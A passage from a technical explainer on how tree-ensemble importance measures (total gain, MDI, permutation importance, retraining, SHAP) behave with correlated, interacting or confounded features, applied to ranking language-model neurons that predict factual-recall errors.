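The noisy neuron ranks first, although the ten copies together carry twice as much information, an effect called *dilution*. With only two copies, each would tie with the noisy neuron at 0.5 bit, and adding a third would put the noisy neuron ahead. A feature can therefore rank low because many columns carry the same information, even if each of them predicts the label perfectly.

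Louppe demonstrates dilution with a seven-segment display, the kind used on calculators. The features are the seven segments, each on or off, and the label is the digit shown. The lower-left segment has the highest MDI, 0.656 of the 3.321 bits total, but it falls to last place after he adds five copies of it.

Correlation can also raise a feature's score. Scornet finds that correlated inputs are more likely to be chosen for splits and tend to have higher MDI than independent ones when each correlated input has its own effect on the target. For example, the target could be the sum of three neurons with variance 1, where the first two have a correlation of 0.9 and the third is independent of them. The sum of the first two has a variance of 2 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. By Scornet's result for independent groups of features, they share an MDI of 3.8, or 1.9 each on average, while the third has an MDI of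 1. All three have the same coefficient, but when the first neuron is high, the second usually is too, so a split on either captures most of the effect of both.

### When one copy takes the credit

When a greedy tree can split on any column, the ten copies tie at the root with a gain of 1 bit each, compared with 0.5 for the noisy neuron. If the algorithm goes through the columns in order and changes its choice only for a strictly higher gain, it picks the first copy. The other nine then provide no gain in either branch.

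| Trees | Copy 1 | Each other copy | Noisy neuron | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully randomised | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Noisy neuron |
| Greedy, all columns visible | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Copy 1 |

*Masking* occurs when an informative neuron loses its gain because the trees split on a correlated one. In the greedy tree, nine perfect predictors of correctness score the same as neurons that predict nothing.

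One feature can mask another that is only nearly identical to it. Suppose neuron 1 predicts a balanced yes-or-no label perfectly and neuron 2 is wrong on 1% of prompts. In fully randomised trees, their scores are 0.54 and 0.46 bits. A greedy tree always splits on neuron 1 first, which leaves nothing to predict, so the scores become 1 and 0 bits. Louppe uses a similar pair to show that a zero score no longer proves a feature is irrelevant once the trees choose their splits.

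Random forests fall in between because each node considers a random subset of the columns. In the display example, letting the trees choose among all seven segments raises the lower-left segment from 0.656 to 0.835 bits and lowers the lower-right one from 0.225 to 0.120. The middle segment drops from third place to fourth. Random subsets also let irrelevant columns affect the ranking. If each node considers two columns, adding an irrelevant column to the data makes a node less likely to consider neurons 1 and 2 together, so neuron 2 gains some credit.

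Boosting doesn't necessarily correct this, because the masked neuron may still be no better than the favoured one at predicting the errors that later trees are fitted to. If neuron 2 is neuron 1 with extra noise, for example, neuron 1 remains the better choice in every tree. Real neurons may differ so little that the choice between them depends on which landmarks are in the training set. Changing the sample, or hiding the favoured neuron from some trees, can then move most of the gain to another neuron while barely changing the ensemble's accuracy.

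In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue that boosting worsens the concentration of importance in one of several correlated features. They simulated groups of five features with correlations of 0.9 and equal true importance. As they added trees to a single ensemble, the top feature's share of its group's importance grew steadily. The share stayed flat when they spread the same number of trees over independently trained ensembles. They measured importance with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features, so the result may not apply exactly to gain.

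Their explanation is that the feature chosen first keeps a slight advantage in the errors left for later trees. A small calculation gives the opposite result for neurons that make independent mistakes. Suppose two neurons each match the language model's correctness on 90% of prompts, all values are coded as +1 or −1, and the trees use squared error with a learning rate of 0.5. The first tree splits on neuron 1 and moves its predictions by 0.4 in each direction. The average remaining error is then ±0.4 on the two sides of neuron 1 and about ±0.54 on the two sides of neuron 2. The gain per prompt from the next split is the square of these averages, 0.16 for neuron 1 and 0.30 for neuron 2, so the second tree splits on neuron 2, which can correct some of neuron 1's mistakes. Fitting errors in sequence therefore doesn't always favour the first neuron, and the concentration in the simulation may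 have another cause.

### Why activations are a hard case

Superposition is one of several reasons a language model's activations contain overlapping information. It can make one neuron correlate with two groups of neurons that represent unrelated concepts. If the trees split on that neuron because of one concept, they also reduce the gain available to the neurons that represent the other.

Neurons in different layers may also respond to the same information. For example, what layer 10 adds to the residual stream at the last subject token remains available to the MLP blocks in layers 11 to 24 unless another block removes it. A table of neurons from all 24 layers gives the trees more near-identical columns to split on than a table from one layer, and the extra columns can lower a neuron's rank even though the language model is unchanged.

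A concept can also correspond to a direction spread across many neurons, each carrying a weak, noisy part of it. Suppose 50 neurons each have a correlation of 0.4 with a concept that predicts correctness, and their noise is independent. The average of all 50 has a correlation of 0.95 with the concept. A linear probe can use that average, but a tree with six levels can test at most six of the neurons for any one prompt, and the average of six has a correlation of only 0.73.

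A single neuron that has a correlation of 0.6 with another, equally predictive concept would probably rank above all 50. The pattern resembles dilution among copies, but any two of these neurons have a correlation of only 0.16, so looking for strongly correlated columns would not reveal that they belong together.

### Neurons that are informative only together

Greedy trees have the most difficulty with interactions where neither neuron predicts anything alone. Suppose neurons A and B are each on for half the prompts, independently of each other, and the language model is correct exactly when one is on and the other is off. Together they determine the label, but splitting on either one leaves both groups evenly mixed between correct and incorrect answers. Fully randomised trees with unlimited data would give each neuron 0.5 bit of gain.

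A greedy tree gains nothing from making the first split on A or B. In a table of 6,400 neurons where nothing else is informative, each is as likely as any other neuron to be chosen at the root by chance. An ensemble of 100 trees, each with two levels of splits, has about a 3% chance of splitting on either of them at any root. Choosing features at random would not solve this in practice. In a fully randomised tree cut off at six levels, only about one branch in 1.4 million would contain both neurons. The theorem's guarantee that every relevant feature has a positive score therefore depends on training far more trees than anyone would.

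In most interactions, each neuron is somewhat informative on its own, but its gain still depends on the order of the splits. If the language model is correct only when A and B are both on, the first split gains 0.311 bits and the second gains 0.5. A and B have identical roles, yet a single tree ranks whichever it tests second well above the other, as with B in the earlier A/B example. Over many trees in which each comes first equally often, both average 0.406 bits.

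Scornet similarly concludes that MDI has no single correct value when the target is a product of the inputs, because trees that fit equally well can divide the variance differently. He finds that a consistent score then requires averaging many trees, which isn't necessary in the additive case.

Copies of one feature can also misleadingly raise the score of another feature it interacts with. In the example where exactly one neuron must be on, the whole bit goes to whichever neuron completes the pair. If A has ten copies, at least one of them usually comes before B. In fully randomised trees, B's score therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.91 bits, even though B itself hasn't changed, and the score of each copy of A falls to 0.009 bits. Louppe's simulation of the same kind of pair shows this pattern as he adds copies.

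### How much published rankings move

Most measurements of instability use SHAP values rather than gain, but competition between correlated features affects both. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) report unstable importances in 68% of 77 public datasets. They also prove that when features are interchangeable, no ranking can simultaneously agree with each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in a definite order. This is because equally good models can rank such features in opposite orders. Allowing ties avoids the problem, and seems right for copies of a neuron, which have no true order.

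The same paper predicts how unevenly boosting divides importance between two features with correlation ρ. The feature chosen first should receive 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much as the other, or 5.3 times as much at a correlation of 0.9. This is at best a rough guide for total gain, because the derivation assumes that importance is proportional to the number of splits, and early splits usually gain more than late ones. The paper also gives a correction that multiplies ρ² by the fraction of the signal that one tree captures. If that fraction is one half, the ratio at a correlation of 0.9 falls to 1.7.

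Caraker and colleagues studied first-mover bias using a breast cancer dataset whose columns include the radius, perimeter and area of the same tumours. The best single XGBoost ensemble had a ranking stability of 0.376, where 1 means that repeated runs agree perfectly. Averaging importances over a diverse set of ensembles raised the stability to 0.925. On simulated data with correlations of 0.9, the single ensemble already reached 0.958 and averaging raised this only to about 0.977, so a ranking's stability depends heavily on the dataset.

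A study of legal search provides total-gain shares from repeated runs. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Structure and Lineage Evidence for Vietnamese Statutory Article Retrieval on DRiLL*, trained LightGBM to find the articles of law that answer a question. DRiLL is a dataset of legal questions and 59,636 articles. The inputs to the trees were measures of how well an article fits the question, including scores from language models, and none were activations. One ensemble, the ranker, ordered up to 500 candidate articles, and another, the selector, chose the answer from the top ten. The table gives the shares of total gain for three groups of added features, as means and standard deviations over five seeds. (A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run.)

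| Group | Features | Share in the ranker | Share in the selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and form of the article | 10 | 0.50 ± 0.01% | 2.87 ± 0.16% |
| Support from the same law | 3 | 4.65 ± 2.11% | 8.04 ± 0.57% |
| Citations and amendments | 14 | 2.38 ± 0.19% | 7.28 ± 0.32% |

For the same-law group, the standard deviation is 45% of the mean in the ranker and 7% in the selector. Moving gain among the group's three features would not change their sum, so the ranker's gain must have shifted between this group and the other columns. The trees may not be the only cause, because each seed also changed the hypothetical passages that a language model wrote to help the search.

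Nguyen and Nguyen caution that correlated inputs may substitute for one another, that raw totals are not comparable between ensembles with different objectives, and that their feature groups differ in size. The same-law and citation groups have similar total selector gain, but the same-law group has about five times as much per feature. Five features had zero gain in every run, but Nguyen and Nguyen don't take this as proof that they are irrelevant, because the same information might be useful if encoded differently. They also state that gain describes how the fitted trees use the features, not causal importance, and that they have not yet tested the features by removing them.

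Importances can differ even more between different kinds of ensemble. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, trained XGBoost, a random forest and LightGBM to detect peer reviews written by language models. The inputs were eight scores for the text, such as how uniform its language is. All three ensembles reached 99.61% accuracy on the same test set. When each ensemble's importances are scaled so that the top feature has 1, the uniformity score has 0.03 in XGBoost, 0.67 in the random forest and 0.93 in LightGBM.

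The eight scores have correlations as high as 0.83, so the ensembles could reach the same accuracy by relying on different scores. But Văduva and colleagues describe only XGBoost's importances as based on gain. If they left LightGBM at its default, its importances are split counts, and part of the disagreement between the rankings comes from comparing two different measures. A fair comparison would use total gain for both boosting libraries and MDI for the forest.

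A simple way to measure instability is to count how many different features reach the top of the ranking over several runs. *Local MDI+* (2025) does this with five random forests per dataset, trained with different seeds, although it ranks features separately for each row. In the running case, an experimenter could list the top 20 neurons from each of five ensembles and count the different neurons. The count would be 20 if all five lists contained the same neurons and 100 if no two lists shared any.

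### Random column sampling

Training each tree on a random subset of the columns gives masked neurons a chance to receive gain. Suppose the table has thousands of columns and the algorithm always picks the first available copy among the ten. If each tree uses half the columns, the first copy is picked in half the trees, the second in a quarter, and the tenth in about one in a thousand. If each tree uses only a tenth of the columns, the split is much more even, with the first copy picked in 10% of the trees and the tenth in about 4%.

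However, about 35% of these trees are given none of the copies and have to use weaker neurons instead. Strong sampling therefore reduces masking but increases the gain of neurons with little or no information, and it may lower accuracy. Caraker and colleagues sampled between 10% and 50% of the columns for each tree, and they also describe sampling as weakening the concentration without removing it.

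### Repeated fits and rank intervals

Training many ensembles shows which positions in the ranking are stable. The experimenter can fit 100 ensembles, record each neuron's rank in every one, and report the range that contains the middle 90% of its ranks. If the ranges of two neurons overlap strongly, the experimenter needs a further test before ranking one above the other.

Changing only the seed between fits has no effect under XGBoost's defaults, because every tree uses all the rows and columns. The short code recipe in *The Attribution Impossibility* changes only the seed and, as printed, appears to train the same ensemble 25 times. It is better to train each ensemble on a different random 80% of the landmarks, drawn without replacement, and to shuffle the column order so that ties do not always favour the same neuron.

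Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of fits needed to order two features:

M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

Here Δ is the average difference between the two features' importances, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one fit to the next. If two neurons differ by an average of 1 percentage point of the total gain, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the formula gives 25 fits. The order of the two averages should then be right about 95% of the time. Their stricter test treats the features as tied unless the average difference is at least 1.96σ/√M. Meeting that threshold in this example would take 35 fits.

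Averaging the importances over the fits removes masking but not dilution. In the ten-copies example, each copy ranks first in about a tenth of the greedy fits and scores zero in the rest. Its average is 0.1 bit, the same as in fully randomised trees, and the noisy neuron returns to first place with 0.5 bit. Even a perfectly stable ranking can therefore put a group's most informative neurons near the bottom.

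### Summing gain over clusters

Summing the gains of correlated neurons deals with both problems when the neurons are close copies. The ten copies total 1 bit whether the gain is divided equally among them or all goes to one, so the cluster ranks above the noisy neuron in both cases, even with a single ensemble.

To form the clusters, the experimenter can correlate the neurons' activations across the training prompts and join neurons whose correlation is above 0.9 in absolute value. There are about 12 billion pairs among 153,600 neurons, but only neurons with some gain need to be compared with the rest. If the ensemble uses 300 neurons, this takes about 46 million correlations. The comparison also identifies the masked neurons, which would otherwise be left out of experiments on the language model.

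The experimenter should fix the clusters before looking at the gains, since a boundary drawn afterwards could favour a preferred neuron. The cutoff of 0.9 is arbitrary, so it is worth checking whether the top clusters stay the same at 0.8. To account for differences in cluster size, the experimenter can compute each cluster's total gain in every shuffled-label run, compare its real total with its shuffled totals, and correct for the number of clusters tested.

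Clustering by correlation doesn't help with a concept spread over 50 weakly correlated neurons, and a linear probe is a better tool for that case. Clustering can also separate interacting neurons, since A and B can be uncorrelated even when the predictive value of each depends on the other. To find interactions, the experimenter can train a second ensemble with only one split per tree. A neuron that ranks high in the deeper ensemble but has no gain in the single-split ensemble may rank high because of an interaction. The experimenter can test this by retraining the deeper ensemble without the suspected partner and checking whether the neuron's gain disappears.

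## What other importance measures say about the same trees

Total gain depends on the order of the splits, so it can misdescribe even the trees, apart from anything the ranking implies about the language model. Permutation importance, retraining without a feature and SHAP values each measure something different about the trees, and each can rank the features differently.

### A feature that matters more but gains less

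*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that score a patient's disease risk from two symptoms. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common, and each tree's training labels equal its outputs.

| Fever | Cough | Tree 1 | Tree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 10 |
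| yes | yes | 80 | 90 |

Gain here is the fall in mean squared error. Tree 1 starts by predicting the average, 20, for everyone, with an error of 1,200. It splits on fever first, which reduces the error to 800, a gain of 400 for fever. A split on cough within the fever group removes the remaining 800, so cough accounts for 67% of the total gain.

Tree 2 adds 10 to the score whenever the patient has a cough. A first split on cough now gains 625, against 400 for fever, so the tree starts with cough. The later split on fever gains 800. Cough's share of the total gain falls to 44% and fever ranks first, although cough now has a larger effect on the output and fever's effect hasn't changed. Lundberg and colleagues call a measure *inconsistent* if a feature's score can fall when its effect on the output grows.

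The fall in cough's gain depends partly on a tie in tree 1, where the two symptoms are equally good first splits. If the algorithm had split on cough first, cough's gain would have been only 400 and would have risen in tree 2. But the ranking within tree 2 involves no tie. Cough is the better first split there, which leaves the larger second gain to fever, so fever ranks first.

*Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), an earlier version of the work, likens gain to measuring the features' effects in only one order. Averaging the gains over both orders gives each symptom 600 in tree 1, and gives cough 825 and fever 600 in tree 2, which matches their effects. A random forest that considers one randomly chosen symptom at each node would approach this average. A forest that considers both symptoms would split on cough first nearly every time, and would rank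 fever first no matter how many trees it had.

### Shuffling a feature

*Permutation importance* measures how much the accuracy of the trained trees depends on a feature. The experimenter shuffles one neuron's column among the held-out prompts, leaving the trees, the labels and the other columns unchanged. Each prompt then has some other prompt's activation for that neuron, and the score is

average loss with the column shuffled − average loss with the original column

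For random forests, Zhou and Hooker describe a version that shuffles each tree's out-of-bag rows and averages the results over the trees. Both versions change numbers in the table but, unlike ablation, change nothing inside the language model.

In tree 1, shuffling cough gives half the patients the wrong cough value. Half of those patients have a fever, and for them the output is wrong by 80. They are a quarter of all patients, so the mean squared error rises by 80²/4, or 1,600. Shuffling fever has the same effect. In tree 2, shuffling cough raises the error by 2,050 and shuffling fever raises it by 1,600, so cough correctly ranks first.

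Permutation importance also scores null features more accurately than total gain does. If a neuron is independent of the labels and of the other neurons, shuffling it on held-out prompts replaces one set of random values with another, so its expected score is zero even if the trees split on it often. On the training prompts, its score would usually be positive because the trees have fitted a chance association between the neuron and the labels.

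The scores are noisy when there are few held-out prompts. With 240 landmarks, one changed prediction moves the accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. Averaging over many shuffles removes the randomness of the shuffling, but not the uncertainty from having only 240 landmarks.

### Retraining without a feature

Deleting a column and training a new ensemble shows whether the remaining features can replace the missing one. The feature's score is the rise in held-out loss. In the symptom example, retraining tree 2 without cough raises the error by 1,025, and retraining it without fever raises the error by 800. Each figure is half the feature's permutation score, because a tree still splits on the wrong values after a shuffle, whereas a tree retrained without the feature predicts an average.

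Retraining the ensemble without each of 6,400 neurons in turn would be slow, but most of the runs are unnecessary. With XGBoost's default settings, removing a neuron that the trees never split on leaves the ensemble unchanged, so an ensemble with 300 splits needs at most 300 retrainings.

The effect of removing several features together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Şakiroğlu, Güvenir and Kaya (2026), in *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs*, trained XGBoost to predict how many people would get a quiz question wrong, using nine measurements of the question. They could remove any one of three measurements without increasing the error. Removing one pair of the three reduced the root mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.12, but removing either of the other pairs, or all three, raised it to 0.14. A feature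 may be dispensable only as long as another remains. With 155 questions and a fifth of them used for testing, differences this small could also be noise.

Retraining can also show that features with a large share of the gain contribute little to accuracy. In one comparison, *BEACON*, the hallucination detector with 31 features, had an AUROC of 0.7885 with all its features and 0.7795 with only four. Those four reportedly account for about 30% of the importance. The other 27, with roughly 70% of the gain, therefore added 0.009 to the AUROC, which is well within the uncertainty for a test set of that size. This casts doubt on *BEACON*'s claim that the remaining features are "essential, not redundant".

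### SHAP values

A *SHAP value* is a feature's share of one prediction. Let v(S) be the trees' average output for a prompt when only the features in the set S are known. The SHAP value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ over sets S without j of [k! (p − k − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

where k is the number of features in S and p is the total number. The weights are the same as in Louppe's theorem about MDI, so a SHAP value is the average change in the output when feature j becomes known, over every order in which the features could become known.

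For a patient with both symptoms, tree 1 has an average output of 20 when neither symptom is known, 40 when either one is known, and 80 when both are. Fever adds 20 if it is learned first and 40 if it is learned second, so its SHAP value is the average, 30. Cough also has a SHAP value of 30, and the two values add up to the difference between 20 and 80. When Lundberg and colleagues asked 34 people recruited online to divide these 60 points, an equal split was the most common answer, which supports SHAP only for a simple, symmetrical case.

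People usually rank features over a whole table by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values across the rows. By this measure, both symptoms score 20 in tree 1. In tree 2, cough scores 25 and fever scores 20.

Computing v(S) for one tree means following the prompt's branch at a split on a known feature and averaging both branches at a split on an unknown one, weighted by their shares of the training rows. Doing this for every subset of the 6,400 neurons would be impossible. The Tree SHAP algorithm of Lundberg and colleagues goes through each tree once and tracks what fraction of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf. The amount of computation grows with trees × leaves × depth², which is 7,200 for 100 trees with eight leaves and a depth of three, and hardly depends on the number of neurons in the table.

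All three measures reverse the total-gain ranking for the depth-two tree in the earlier A/B example, where the language model was correct when the two neurons were both on or both off.

| Measure on the A/B tree | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 0.5 | 0.986 |
| Fall in accuracy after shuffling | 50 points | 37.5 points |
| Fall in accuracy after retraining without it | 50 points | 25 points |
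| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.31 | 0.19 |

For the SHAP values, the tree's output is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong". Shuffling changes B's value less often than A's, because B is on for six of the eight prompts and A is on for four.

### SHAP values and null features

A SHAP value measures how far a feature moves the trees' output, whether or not the movement improves the prediction, because its calculation does not use the label.

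Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, trained XGBoost to predict which web pages ChatGPT would cite for a query. They measured accuracy by how well the trees ranked the candidate pages within each query. The query's language and purpose are the same for all its candidates, so on their own these features cannot change that ranking. They still received between 10% and 23% of the total absolute SHAP value, because they shift every candidate's output together.

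Null features receive credit for the same reason. *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (Loecher, 2023) repeats Strobl and colleagues' experiment. When no column was informative, the average absolute SHAP values were biased towards columns with many distinct values, though less strongly than MDI. This bias still distorted the ranking when only the two-category column was informative. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the bias of SHAP values grew with tree depth.

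Loecher also trained a forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and included each passenger's ID number as a feature. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value, well ahead of ticket class. Scrambling the IDs barely changed how widely their SHAP values varied, which strongly suggests that the IDs carried no information.

Computing SHAP values on held-out rows reduces the problem but does not solve it. The trees still split on the null feature, so it changes their output, and taking absolute values prevents its positive and negative contributions from cancelling out.

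To check SHAP values, Loecher trains one forest on each half of the data and uses both to compute the values for the same rows. The two sets of values should be correlated only for features with a real effect. In a simulation with 240 rows, one forest's SHAP values explained 91% of the variance in the other's for the informative feature, and at most 5% for each null feature. The proposed correction fits a line that predicts the out-of-sample SHAP values from the in-sample ones, then multiplies the in-sample values by the line's slope, which shrinks the null features' values towards zero.

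Low agreement can also occur when two neurons are near copies. One ensemble may split on the first and the other on the second, and both neurons would then fail the check even though both are informative.

### Copies of a feature

Correlated features are a problem for all of these measures. Suppose ten neurons are exact copies of each other and predict whether the language model is correct, but the trees split only on the first copy.

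| Measure | Copy 1 | Each other copy |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | all the credit | 0 |
| Permutation importance | all the credit | 0 |
| Retraining without it | 0 | 0 |
| Tree SHAP | all the credit | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | one tenth | one tenth |

Retraining without one copy at a time gives each of the ten copies a score of zero because another copy takes its place. Permutation importance can also give all ten a score of zero. If ten trees each split on a different copy and vote on the answer, shuffling one copy changes at most one vote for each prompt, so the final predictions stay the same.

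SHAP's result depends on how it fills in unknown features. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, distinguish three methods. The interventional method, also called marginal, draws the unknown values from other rows, ignoring the known ones. The conditional method draws values that are plausible given the known ones. The path-dependent method uses the row counts stored in the trees, as in the algorithm above.

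The conditional method gives copy 2 a share of the credit even though the trees never use it, because knowing copy 2 reveals copy 1. Loecher considers conditional values more discerning when features are correlated. They are useful for finding every neuron that carries the information. The interventional method is better for describing what the trees use, since changing copy 2 would not change their output.

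Near copies also create a problem for any method that mixes values from different rows. Suppose a neuron in layer 10 and another in layer 11 are almost always high or low together. Shuffling only one of them creates rows where one is high and the other is low, a combination the language model may never produce. The trees still make predictions for these rows, but they were trained on few or no rows like them. Zhou and Hooker cite this objection to permutation importance, and it also applies to interventional SHAP values.

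An experimenter can reduce these problems by treating each cluster of correlated neurons as one feature. This means shuffling every neuron in the cluster with the same reordering of prompts, or deleting the whole cluster before retraining. For SHAP, it means adding up the cluster's values for each prompt before taking the absolute value, so that opposite contributions cancel.

### Direction and single predictions

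Total gain doesn't show whether high activations push the prediction toward "correct" or "wrong", because two splits that separate these classes equally well have the same gain even if their directions are opposite.

SHAP values have a sign, so plotting a neuron's SHAP values against its activations shows the direction of its effect, though the plot can also show that there is no single direction. In the A/B example, turning B on raises the prediction when A is on and lowers it when A is off. An effect can also vary in size. In trees that Lundberg and colleagues trained to predict deaths in a health survey, high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

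*SHAP interaction values* separate the effect of a pair of features from the effect of each feature alone. For the patient with both symptoms in tree 1, fever and cough contribute 20 each on their own, and the combination contributes the other 20.

The missing sign matters for *BEACON*'s claim about interactions, which is based partly on an AUROC of 0.28 for cluster entropy, its top feature by gain. The single-feature tests used raw scores without a classifier, and *BEACON* doesn't report setting the direction of each score beforehand. Higher entropy was associated with correct answers in these data, although it was presumably meant to indicate hallucination. Reversing the score gives an AUROC of 0.72, well above the 0.595 of the best other single feature. With over 1,100 test examples, a result this far from 0.5 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

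Interactions may still contribute, but the feature's high gain doesn't require them. Cluster entropy may also have helped the trees to separate questions by benchmark, which would be useful because *BEACON* pooled seven benchmarks whose hallucination rates ranged from 27% to 85%. AUROC was 0.81 on the pooled data but only 0.54 to 0.75 within single benchmarks, though smaller training sets could explain part of the difference. Shuffling cluster entropy only within each benchmark would test this explanation, because the shuffled values would still help to identify the benchmark. If accuracy fell much less than after an ordinary shuffle, much of the feature's importance would come from differences between benchmarks.

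Total gain also can't explain a single prediction, such as why the trees predicted that the language model would be wrong about Belém Tower. A quick way to explain one is to follow the prompt's path through each tree and credit each change in the average output to the feature at that split. For the patient with both symptoms in tree 1, this gives fever 20 and cough 40, whereas SHAP gives each 30. Like total gain, the quick method depends on the order of the splits.

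SHAP rankings for one prediction can also be fragile. Zhu and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict diabetes and calculated how far each SHAP value could move if two unlabelled patients were added to the leaves. For one patient, the SHAP values had magnitudes of 0.137 for blood glucose and 0.130 for body mass index. The ranges overlapped, so it was unclear which mattered more, but both features stayed ahead of all the others.

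### How closely the rankings agree

Few studies directly compare importance measures on the same trees. Şakiroğlu and colleagues ranked their nine measurements by XGBoost's average gain and by SHAP. The top two and the last were the same in both rankings, with minor changes in between. They don't report a correlation between the rankings, and agreement on nine features is little evidence of how the measures would compare on thousands of overlapping neurons.

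Lundberg and colleagues compared measures on an XGBoost ensemble that predicted the sentiment of tweets about airlines from 1,686 word counts. The word "thank" ranked first by gain and by permutation importance, while "to" ranked first by split count. They also tested each method on 2,928 tweets by taking the feature it scored as most negative and replacing that feature's value with its value from a random tweet. Predicted sentiment rose most when the features were selected using SHAP. The test favours SHAP because SHAP can select a different word for each tweet and is designed to measure changes in output.

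Loecher cites Sutera and colleagues, who found that SAGE, which divides the reduction in loss among features the way SHAP divides a prediction, gives results very similar to Gini importance in trees. Loecher also cites Yasodhara and colleagues, who found that both SHAP and Gini rankings had notably low correlations with the true order of the features, even without added noise. Agreement between two measures therefore doesn't show that either is right.

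In the running example, a correlation over all 6,400 neurons would make the rankings look more similar than they are. If the trees use 300 neurons, the other 6,100 score zero on total gain, permutation importance and Tree SHAP. It is better to compare only the 300, or to count how many of the top 20 neurons two rankings share.

| Question about the trees | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which neurons did the splits use to reduce the training loss? | Total gain |
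| Which neurons does the accuracy on new prompts depend on? | Permutation importance on held-out prompts |
| Which neurons could a new ensemble do without? | Retraining without them |
| Which neurons raised or lowered the prediction for this landmark? | SHAP values |

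## Whether a high-gain neuron is one the language model uses

Suppose neuron 1 has the highest total gain, the trees predict well on held-out landmarks, and the gain passes the shuffled-label test. We can then reasonably conclude that neuron 1's activation carries information about whether the language model will answer correctly. These results don't show that the language model relies on neuron 1 to answer, because that depends on what would happen if the activation were different, and the trees' table contains only activations that the language model produced on its own.

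The table doesn't show whether the language model uses neuron 1. Suppose neuron 2, in the same layer, always has the same activation as neuron 1. An engineer could add neuron 1's row of W_out to neuron 2's row and set neuron 1's row to zero. For every prompt, the MLP block's output would stay the same. The recorded activations, the answers, the trees and the total gains would also stay the same, even though neuron 1 would no longer contribute to the answers.

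### Predicting without causing

A neuron at the last subject token affects the answer only if a higher MLP block or a later attention head responds to what it adds to the residual stream. The trees can split on the neuron even if it has no effect on the answer, because its activation is a column in the table they are trained on.

A neuron can also track a *confounder*, something that affects both the neuron and the answers. Suppose half of 1,200 landmarks are famous, and a language model answers correctly for 90% of the famous ones and 30% of the others. Neuron 1 is active exactly when the landmark is famous. If the trees start from the average of 60% and λ is 1, the first split on neuron 1 gains 223, while the best of 10,000 null neurons would gain about 11. The gain is 223 whether neuron 1 helps the model recall the city or has no effect on the answer. A neuron that tracks the length of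 a landmark's name could also have a high gain if long names tend to belong to obscure buildings.

Neurons that are by-products of the real cause are harder to spot. Suppose 50 neurons in early layers each add a little information about the landmark, and a neuron in layer 20 responds to their sum. The late neuron predicts correctness better than any of the 50, so it gets most of the gain. But setting the late neuron to zero might change nothing, because the attention heads can still use what the 50 neurons added.

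Finally, the cause of a failure may be missing from the table. For example, attention heads at the end of the prompt may extract the wrong attribute. The trees will then use whichever recorded neurons happen to be associated with such failures.

A neuron with no gain can still be causal, because another feature may mask it or it may hardly vary across the landmarks. Gain also depends on the label the trees are trained to predict. A neuron that helps produce the answer "Paris" for Parisian landmarks is a poor predictor of correctness in general, because the language model is also right about many landmarks elsewhere. Trees trained to predict correctness will tend to gain more from features that indicate how well the language model knows a subject than from the neurons that hold the facts.

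### Popularity and two kinds of error

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how much of a probe's success the subject's popularity could explain. They asked LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences and used monthly Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. LLaMA answered correctly for 5% of the least popular subjects and 52% of the most popular.

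They also divided the errors by how strongly each one depended on the subject. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, and otherwise *unassociated*. For example, completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is an associated error, since the two names often occur together. LLaMA made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

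The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers. The two probes used vectors from the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

| Predictor | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe at the final token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Page views alone | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

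Page views predict unassociated errors nearly as well as the probe at the last subject token in LLaMA, and better than it in Mistral. This doesn't prove that the probe detects popularity. Popular subjects appear more often in training data, so a language model learns more about them, and a neuron involved in recall would also correlate with page views. To tell whether a neuron tracks popularity or is involved in recall, one has to compare subjects of similar popularity and then intervene on the neuron.

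Associated errors are harder to detect because, according to Cheang and colleagues, the language model produces them by the same recall process as correct answers. When they corrupted the vectors at the subject tokens, the output changed in a similar pattern for correct answers and associated errors, and much less for unassociated errors. These vectors also had almost the same length for correct answers and associated errors, but were about 5% shorter for unassociated errors in the middle layers. Their attention results are weaker evidence than these tests on the subject vectors, because they used attention to define the two groups of errors.

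This is a problem for the running case even though all its prompts ask about the same relation. A language model might place the Palace of Versailles in Paris because the two are closely associated, and its activations at "Versailles" could look just like those for a landmark it places correctly. A high-gain neuron at this position may therefore reflect strong associations with the subject, whether or not they lead to the right city.

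The distinction also mattered when the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse questions it would get wrong. After training on 1,000 unassociated errors and 1,000 correct answers, the model refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of new associated ones. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new associated errors.

### Detectors outside their training data

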